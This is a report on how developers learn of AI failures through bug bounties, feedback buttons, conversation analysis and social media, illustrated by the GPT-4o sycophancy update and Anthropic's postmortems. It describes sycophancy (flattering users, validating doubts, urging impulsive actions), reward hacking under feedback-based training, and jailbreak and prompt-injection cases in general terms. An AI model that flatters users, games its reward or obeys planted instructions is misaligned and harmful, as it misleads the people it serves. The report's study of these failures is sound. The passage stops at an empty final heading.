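# How AI failures found by users reach the developers who can fix them

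## What has to happen between a user noticing a failure and a developer fixing it?

AI companies test their systems before release, but many more people then use them for things the testers never tried. Some of these users find failures, such as a wrong answer that could hurt somebody, an assistant that leaks private data, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its own rules. Reports of these failures reach developers by several routes, most of them borrowed from software security, where companies have spent about three decades learning to accept reports from outsiders. The practice is newer and much less settled in AI.

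Getting reports to developers matters because a standard argument for releasing AI systems early and widely is that developers learn fastest from real use. That argument holds only if developers hear about the failures users find. If ten thousand people meet a failure and none of them reports it, the developer learns nothing unless its own monitoring catches the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems and concluded that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present": people do not file reports, or leave out critical details, or send them where the relevant parties never see them. The paper, which also proposes its own reporting system, rests on consultations with 49 experts and not on a count of lost reports, so its conclusion is more an informed judgement than a measurement.

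### The terms

Longpre and colleagues use *flaw* as their broadest term, for a set of conditions or behaviours of an AI system that allows the violation of a safety, security or other policy, written or unwritten. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have hurt anybody yet. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms when calculating a child's medicine dose.

An *incident* is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a chatbot had made up. A *vulnerability* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An example would be an email assistant that will forward its owner's bank statements if a stranger hides instructions to do so in a message. Security professionals use the word *vulnerability*, while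 safety engineers say *hazard* for much the same thing.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work by concealing harmful intent, as McGregor and colleagues describe. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, then explain it when the user asks for a scene in a burglary novel. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as a fixed paragraph that gets an answer to almost any question about break-ins when the user pastes it in front. Developers pay very different amounts for the two. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge, while many companies pay nothing for a prompt that works on a single request.

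### The five channels

*In-product feedback* is anything a user can send from inside the app, such as a thumbs-down, a comment or a report form. Many users instead post the failure on social media, where the developer's staff may not see it. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting the kinds of flaws its rules cover. In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. An *abuse report* is a complaint that a person has used an AI system to harm someone, or that an AI agent has acted to harm someone. The sender is often a victim who has never used the product.

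Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The share was highest among data science platforms, at 68%, but only 8% among companies that provide the models themselves.

### One failure, stage by stage

In an invented example of a dosing flaw, a father tells a chatbot that his daughter weighs 33 pounds, discusses her fever for ten minutes, and then asks how much medicine to give her. In about one in five such conversations, the chatbot calculates the dose for a weight of 33 kilograms instead of 15.

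Someone first has to encounter the failure. This one appears only in a long conversation where the weight is given early on, so a tester who typed one-line questions would have missed it. OpenAI acknowledged in older rules for its security bounty that it "can't predict every way people will use or misuse our technology".

Then the father has to recognise the failure, which is hard because a wrong dose looks exactly like a right one. He notices only because the label on the bottle lists a smaller dose. The lawyers with the invented case law filed their briefs without noticing. Some flaws are nearly invisible to any single user. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, which may look minor in one conversation but be severe across a whole population.

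Next he has to *decide to report*. He has avoided the harm, he has a sick child, and he gains nothing by writing in. Even people who regularly report flaws told Longpre and colleagues that long forms with many required fields would put them off. Fear also plays a part. The team changed the label "policy violations" on its draft form to "potential policy violations" because the original wording implied that the reporter was admitting to something. Only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports.

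If he does decide to report, he has to *pick a channel*. Many AI flaw researchers in the same consultations did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a worried parent is unlikely to know about them. If he finds a bug bounty, it is probably the wrong place for his report. The nearest category to his is hallucination, meaning false output that the model presents as fact. Piao and colleagues found seven vendor policies that mentioned hallucination, and one of them accepted it. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will process) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google asks people to send content-based safety concerns through in-product feedback, because that route records the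 model version and the user's context. So the father presses thumbs-down and types "wrong dose, too high", which is the easiest option and may well be the right one.

The developer has to *triage* the report, sorting it by validity, severity and responsible team. The father's four words arrive among complaints about tone and formatting, and it is partly luck whether anyone sees a child-safety problem in them. Better-informed reporters could fail here too. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants filed 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor and colleagues describe how the reviewers ran quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, most often because a report showed one instance of a known kind of failure, with no evidence of a systematic flaw. The father's report has the same weakness because it rests on a single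 conversation.

Suppose somebody does pick up the report and tries to *reproduce* the failure. She pastes the user's last question into a new chat, but without his earlier mention of pounds, the chatbot asks for the weight and gets the dose right. She needs the whole conversation. Even then, the error appears only one time in five, so she has about a 51% chance of not seeing it in three attempts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

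The developer then has to *assign* the problem to a team that can make changes, and that team has to *mitigate* it. A quick mitigation would be to add a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation) telling the model to confirm units before giving any dose. A slower, more thorough one would be to train the model further on conversations where units are mentioned early but needed later.

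Finally, somebody has to check the fix. Twenty test runs would miss a flaw that still occurs in one run in five only about 1% of the time, but they would miss a flaw that occurs in one run in fifty about two-thirds of the time. The check also has to include ordinary questions about doses, in case the chatbot has stopped answering them.

### Which team can change what

Companies divide the work and name their teams differently, but broadly, five groups can act on a report. Their powers overlap little, as the dosing error shows.

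| Team | What it can change | What it could do about the dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's behaviour, through further training | Correct the error itself, slowly |
| Safeguard classifiers | The separate systems that block harmful prompts and answers | Very little, since the question is innocent and the answer looks normal |
| Product engineering | The system prompt, the tools, the interface and the way the parts connect | Add a units check quickly |
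| Trust and safety | Usage rules, and action against accounts that break them | Nothing, as nobody has misused anything |
| Security | Access controls, data protection and the surrounding software | Nothing, as nobody has broken in and no data has leaked |

A security reviewer who gets the father's report can correctly close it as out of scope under the rules, but the flaw remains. Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI reports. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact, and seven said that the behaviour was what they expected of the model. Amazon's phrase for such cases was "no clear application security impact", which describes one team's remit and leaves open whether anyone else should act.

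The obvious remedy for a misdirected report is to forward it to the right team. When OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its older security bounty, it said that its safety and security teams would triage submissions and might move them between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership". But a report also has to get from a bounty team to the people who train the model or maintain the product. Developers in the FLARE-AI consultations asked for clearer routing to their own internal teams, which suggests that this step is not automatic.

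Outsiders often cannot tell which team can fix a failure they find. At DEF CON, OLMo ran with a second model, WildGuard, which was meant to catch harmful prompts and answers. While going through the reports, the reviewers discovered that when WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This way of connecting the two models made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see the setup, so a hacker who blamed OLMo's training would have had good evidence of a failure but sent it to the wrong team.

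### Why software bug reporting fits models badly

Model flaws differ in several ways at once from the textbook software bug, in which the same input always causes the same crash, an engineer finds the faulty lines, and a patch removes them. Many real software bugs are also messier than the textbook case.

AI models' behaviour is probabilistic. Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that outputs differ with context, which makes reports harder to reproduce and their validity harder to judge. One answer is to set a threshold, as OpenAI's safety bounty does by accepting reports of an attacker's text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Such a rule keeps out flukes, but it measures how reliably a failure occurs and not how much harm it does. The dosing error would fail the test if it occurred one time in five, yet it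 would still endanger many children in a popular product. Most consumer models also run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see when the developer changes them, so a reviewer may be testing a different model from the one the user reported.

An AI failure often has no single line of code to patch. OpenAI's older bounty rules described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, warns that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Companies can overuse this argument. Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or on a language model. Vendors largely act as if they agree, since 91% of the AI vulnerabilities that their policies define by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised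 access to data, are in scope. OpenAI's newer programme will also consider flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These programmes are therefore least suited to plain bad behaviour, such as a wrong dose or an invented citation, because the remedy may be retraining and the reporter has no discrete step to offer.

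A fix can also do damage, so a developer who has reproduced and understood a reported failure may still have a good reason to leave the behaviour alone. A model trained to be careful about doses may begin refusing to tell any parent how much medicine to give. The DEF CON reviewers found that how harmful some answers were depended on the user's intent, so a refusal would have been wrong for someone with an innocent purpose. Under its policy, GitHub openly accepts some low risks as "a security/usability trade-off".

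The same flaw may also exist in several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues call this a universal flaw because of the number of systems it affects, whereas a "universal jailbreak" is named for the range of requests it works on. Traditional software also has shared flaws, and coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University help researchers and the affected vendors handle them together. Few of the AI researchers in the consultations had heard of these bodies. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so the finder has to notify each company separately. If rival chatbots make the same mistake with pounds and kilograms, the father's thumbs-down doesn't help their users.

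## What do feedback buttons tell a developer?

When the father in the dosing example presses thumbs-down, the developer learns that he disliked the answer and usually receives a copy of the conversation. The copy is more useful than the rating because nobody could reproduce the error without it.

### What each control records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second and records approval or disapproval, but not the reason. A category menu, which often opens after a thumbs-down, lets the user pick from the developer's list of complaints. The menu sorts familiar problems well, but it has no category for a failure the developer did not anticipate. A free-text comment lets the user explain what was wrong and what the right answer would have been. Some coding assistants run in a text terminal without buttons and accept a typed command such as "/bug" that sends a report from the current session.

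Even a click without a comment can send a lot of text. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences. It unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat. This protects users, but if an assistant misbehaves because somebody hid instructions in a shared document, the developer may get the conversation without the document that caused the problem.

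When a user rates a response, OpenAI may train its models on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. In the Playground, OpenAI's test page for programmers, a user who clicks thumbs-down can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. A parent who has described a child's illness may not want to rate the response if they know that doing so can share the whole conversation.

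Developers can read the complaints in these records to find faults, and one well-described case may be enough to identify one. They can also use the ratings in bulk, either to train a model towards answers that people like or to choose between two candidate models by comparing their scores. Bulk use needs thousands of ratings, and averaging them hides the unusual, specific complaints that are most useful for finding faults.

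### How often people click

One of the few published feedback rates comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the reply. Thumbs-down may be more or less common. If the rate were the same, 2,000 wrong doses would produce about two thumbs-down, assuming parents notice a wrong dose as readily as they notice a reply they love.

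The hearts also cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing, and users often add one to end a chat warmly. A developer who counted only hearts would learn little about how well the chatbot handles tax questions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that the Claude conversations people rate differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. The mix can also shift over time. As models get better at basic tasks, people have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation take up a larger share of the ratings even if they have not become more common. Both papers cover which conversations attract ratings more than which people give them.

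### What users write in the conversation itself

Ratings, comments and reports are *explicit feedback*. Users also give *implicit feedback* as they continue a conversation, for example by rewording a question the chatbot misunderstood or typing "no, that's wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative.

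These rates are too high to apply to chatbot use in general. The broad definition of feedback included any request for information missing from the first answer. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study's examples of feedback, and the WildChat sample was small and contained no one-question chats. Even so, the rates would still be well above one heart per thousand messages after a large correction, so people who would never press a button will often tell a chatbot that it has made a mistake.

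Finding these remarks automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had no feedback. Today's models would probably do better.

Positive feedback was a poor guide to good behaviour. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the team found examples of users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model partway through a jailbreak to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some successful attacks.

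A model can also learn the wrong thing from negative feedback. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model use users' complaints to rewrite the answers they criticized, then trained a smaller model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewrites. With WildChat data, the smaller model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.86. Training on rewritten answers from random conversations raised it only to 6.19, so the complaints seemed to help. But on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, the model trained on the complaint-based rewrites scored 23.4, below both its starting score of 26.0 and the 28.7 it reached with random conversations. One explanation the team offers is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows precise instructions less closely.

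Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to use. They deliberately damaged good answers, then asked two models to improve them with and without a simulated user comment. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users is missing its condition and deletes every user. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, went from 43% to 78%. On 1,000 cases of real user feedback, the larger model went from 70% to 89% and the smaller from 26% to 53%.

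The team also suggests that automated judging may partly explain why earlier work found so little benefit. They took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to choose the better of the two revisions. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54% of the time when the smaller model had. Liu and colleagues also used automated judges, so some of their disappointing scores may be due to the judging.

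The results on damaged answers are the stronger part of this reply. On real conversations, the test measured whether a revision did what the user had asked, and a user can be wrong. The automated check also agreed only weakly with human annotators there, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers. The team also had to filter the real feedback heavily. A model classified only 48% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the rest as personal, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan.

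This still gives developers looking for faults a good reason to read the comments. A thumbs-down alone could mean almost anything, but from the father's "wrong dose, too high" an engineer can at least learn where to look and in which direction the answer was off.

### What happens when ratings train the model

Han and colleagues tested the bulk use of feedback fairly directly. They first trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

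| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The chatbot became more cheerful in tone and started saying goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to send hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

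The heart predictor had two other weaknesses that matter more for safety. It tended to give low scores to refusals even when refusing was right, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Meta's researchers filtered some of the bad examples out of the training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety score to keep replies safe. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both heart-trained versions.

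### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met the same problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, a short one in the week it withdrew the update and a longer one on 2 May.

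The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users got into the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the users' ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

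Some coverage simplified the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes close to that, saying the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, and that several changes may have contributed.

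Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in the evaluations and the A/B test. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

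The A/B test was a weak check on this failure because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then tested whether users approved of it, so a model that flatters people would probably pass.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, users soon found ChatGPT agreeing with them on all kinds of prompts, including ones that called for some pushback, and bloggers began collecting examples. Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists looking into the problem had already contacted him. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI does not say how much it learned from the buttons and how much from complaints on social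 media.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first mitigation came about two days after the rollout finished. That is fast, but OpenAI had an earlier model to restore, and a developer that found the same flaw in a brand-new model would not have had one.

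OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions. It also committed to announcing even subtle updates, because it had said little about this one beforehand. In the shorter account, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It kept using thumbs data, and had reason to, since a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong.

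A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because it records only that the user approved. If the father had not had the medicine bottle to hand, he might have rated the chatbot's wrong dose with a thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in Claude's ratings. They used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some of these, the assistant confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. Interactions that the classifier marked as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where a user had visibly come to believe something false. The share was well below average only where users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements. Those transcripts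 often contained regret, for instance from people who wished they hadn't sent a message the assistant wrote for them.

So users gave lower ratings when they recognised a harm. The comparison is limited, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer to the same question, and because each rating covers a whole conversation. But if users had generally noticed and disliked this kind of behaviour, the ratings should have shown it.

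### Reading conversations without waiting for a report

A developer that holds users' conversations can search them for failures that nobody has reported. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this across millions of chats without staff reading them. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. The system groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and a description. The system then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and work down to a narrow one such as bulk text for search engines. On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

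Clio can find misuse that users wouldn't report because they are the ones doing it. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. Clio also found many accounts using the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio because it did not expect its pre-release tests to have covered every risk.

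The system can also help check other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the output of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed some content they should have flagged, such as translations of sexually explicit text. A user whose CV gets blocked might well complain, but someone who receives a forbidden translation has good reason not to report it.

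Privacy limits how much a developer can learn this way. Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and uses a final model to remove any cluster description that still contains private information. An audit using 5,000 conversations found no private data in the clusters that remained. This is not a mathematical guarantee, and Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free-form text. Other researchers have since studied extracting private information from Clio's output (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) and stress-testing similar summaries for leaks (*CanaryBench*, 2026).

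For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off two of these protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, so that it can act against individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to those accounts, and they review the evidence before taking any action. The system excludes customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining any of their data. Anthropic would have to learn of a failure that occurs only in their use from a report.

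Retention rules also limit what a developer can study. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violations, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years, but it keeps ordinary chats only for a limited period. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study how harmful patterns changed over a year because the company keeps those longer, even though they are an unrepresentative sample.

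Clio also works by finding patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for rare events, including a single case of extreme misuse. The dosing error is common enough to form a pattern, but Clio might still miss it because it would probably summarize the father's conversation as a parent asking about a child's medicine, whether the dose was right or wrong. To find the error, an analyst would have to suspect it already and have a model check the arithmetic, or search for parents who told the chatbot that its answer didn't match the label.

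## When do complaints on social media reach the people who can fix a model?

The father in the dosing example could have posted a screenshot on X or Reddit instead of pressing thumbs-down. The post would help only if somebody at the developer saw it, took it seriously and got the whole conversation. The best evidence on when this works comes from a few incidents that developers later explained publicly.

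### Who reads the posts

Engineers and product managers can read complaints on X, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and file public problem reports called *issues*. Community managers, who look after a company's users on these sites, can pass complaints on to them. Executives sometimes answer users themselves.

Developers have documented only part of how complaints on social media reach the people who can fix a model. Anthropic has acknowledged that it knew of a rise in online complaints during one incident and that posts helped it fix another, but it didn't explain in its accounts who read them or how the posts reached the right engineers. Outsiders mostly use the timing of a company's changes to infer that it has listened.

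In April 2026, programmers complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for the software industry, that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts as bcherny, asked one of them to type "/bug" the next time they had the problem and post the report's ID. The command lets Anthropic see the conversation but, he said, nothing else in the user's code. Another user then posted five IDs. Cherny read all five transcripts and replied that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number. He suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. The user tried it and reported similarly poor results, while a second user said it made a huge difference.

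The public complaint got Cherny's attention, but he could diagnose the problem only because the user had also sent private reports. A screenshot would have shown the invented version number, but not that the reasoning behind it was missing. Some readers objected that his answer was buried in a forum thread while the original GitHub issue was closed, so other people with the same problem might never find the setting he suggested.

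### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the model and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first error began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one user could have a bad session while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

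The second came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it calculates the probability of each possible next token. The fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug was harder to find. Parts of the system calculated probabilities at different levels of numerical precision, so they could differ on which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this in December 2024. In late August they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only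 for certain models and sizes of workload. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic had earlier described the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests as only "a small percentage", in a notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*.

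Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, because it could not tell the first complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that one normal conversation in a thousand leads to an online complaint, and a degraded conversation is three times as likely to. If 0.8% of conversations are degraded, complaints rise by 1.6%, which nobody would notice, but if 16% are degraded, they rise by 32%. Complaints did spike on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

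Anthropic's own checks had missed the decline. Before a release, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, does spot checks and tries the change on a small group. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that marks only the final result doesn't record the mistake. Anthropic also said it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a small drop is hard to tell from chance.

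Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those they haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer who read a convincing complaint on Reddit could not simply look up the conversation behind it. This kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic undid the faulty configuration on 2 September. On 4 September it reversed the late-August token change for Claude Haiku 3.5 and deployed a fix for the misdirected requests, though the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September. It then noticed that users were describing similar problems with another model, Opus 3, and reversed the token change there on 12 September. Users' reports therefore helped show that the bug affected more models than the engineers had first found. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed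 the change there too as a precaution.

Afterwards, Anthropic built evaluations better at telling a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It asked people to keep using the "/bug" command and the thumbs-down button.

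### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. There were again three overlapping causes, this time in the product built around the model.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, partly because users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users then complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Anthropic had announced the lower default in a dialog box, which did not reach everyone. One programmer told Cherny that he learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work.

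The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore kept editing files without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

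The third change, made on 16 April, was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

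Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems, either in evaluations or in its staff's own use of the tool. Many employees were using a different version from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from engineers. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

| Problem | Went live | Fixed or withdrawn | Days live |
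|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 17 |
| Lower default reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

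Anthropic published its full explanation 43 days after the first bug went live in 2025 and 50 days after the first change went live in 2026. The times from user report to fix were somewhat shorter, because these periods start when each problem went live. Anthropic's new evaluations did not make the second episode quicker to explain, but it had designed them mainly to detect faults in the systems that serve the model.

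An ordinary software bug in the same product went very differently. On 31 January 2026, Anthropic announced at 20:18 that it had identified a memory leak, posted a link to a GitHub issue, and declared the leak resolved at 21:06 (*Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27*, 2026). The fault was in one version of the program, and users could fix it by updating.

The best-known complaint of the spring came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. On 2 April she filed a GitHub issue based on 234,760 of Claude Code's actions across 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The following Monday, somebody linked to it on Hacker News as *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. Cherny replied about four hours later, and Anthropic restored the higher default the next day.

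The thread may have forced the reversal, but Anthropic says only that it acted after hearing from more customers, and it had been collecting complaints for a month. In the thread, Cherny had offered only to test the higher default for business customers.

Laurenzo had far more data than most people who complain online, but she may still have picked the wrong cause. TechRadar reported that she had noticed performance falling at about the time Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. The logs saved on a user's computer would no longer contain the reasoning, so anyone analysing them could easily think the model had stopped reasoning. Anthropic's eventual postmortem did not list the hidden reasoning as a cause. It also left out the problem Cherny had found in the five transcripts, so some of what users reported may have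 had a cause that the postmortem does not cover.

### Grok in July 2025

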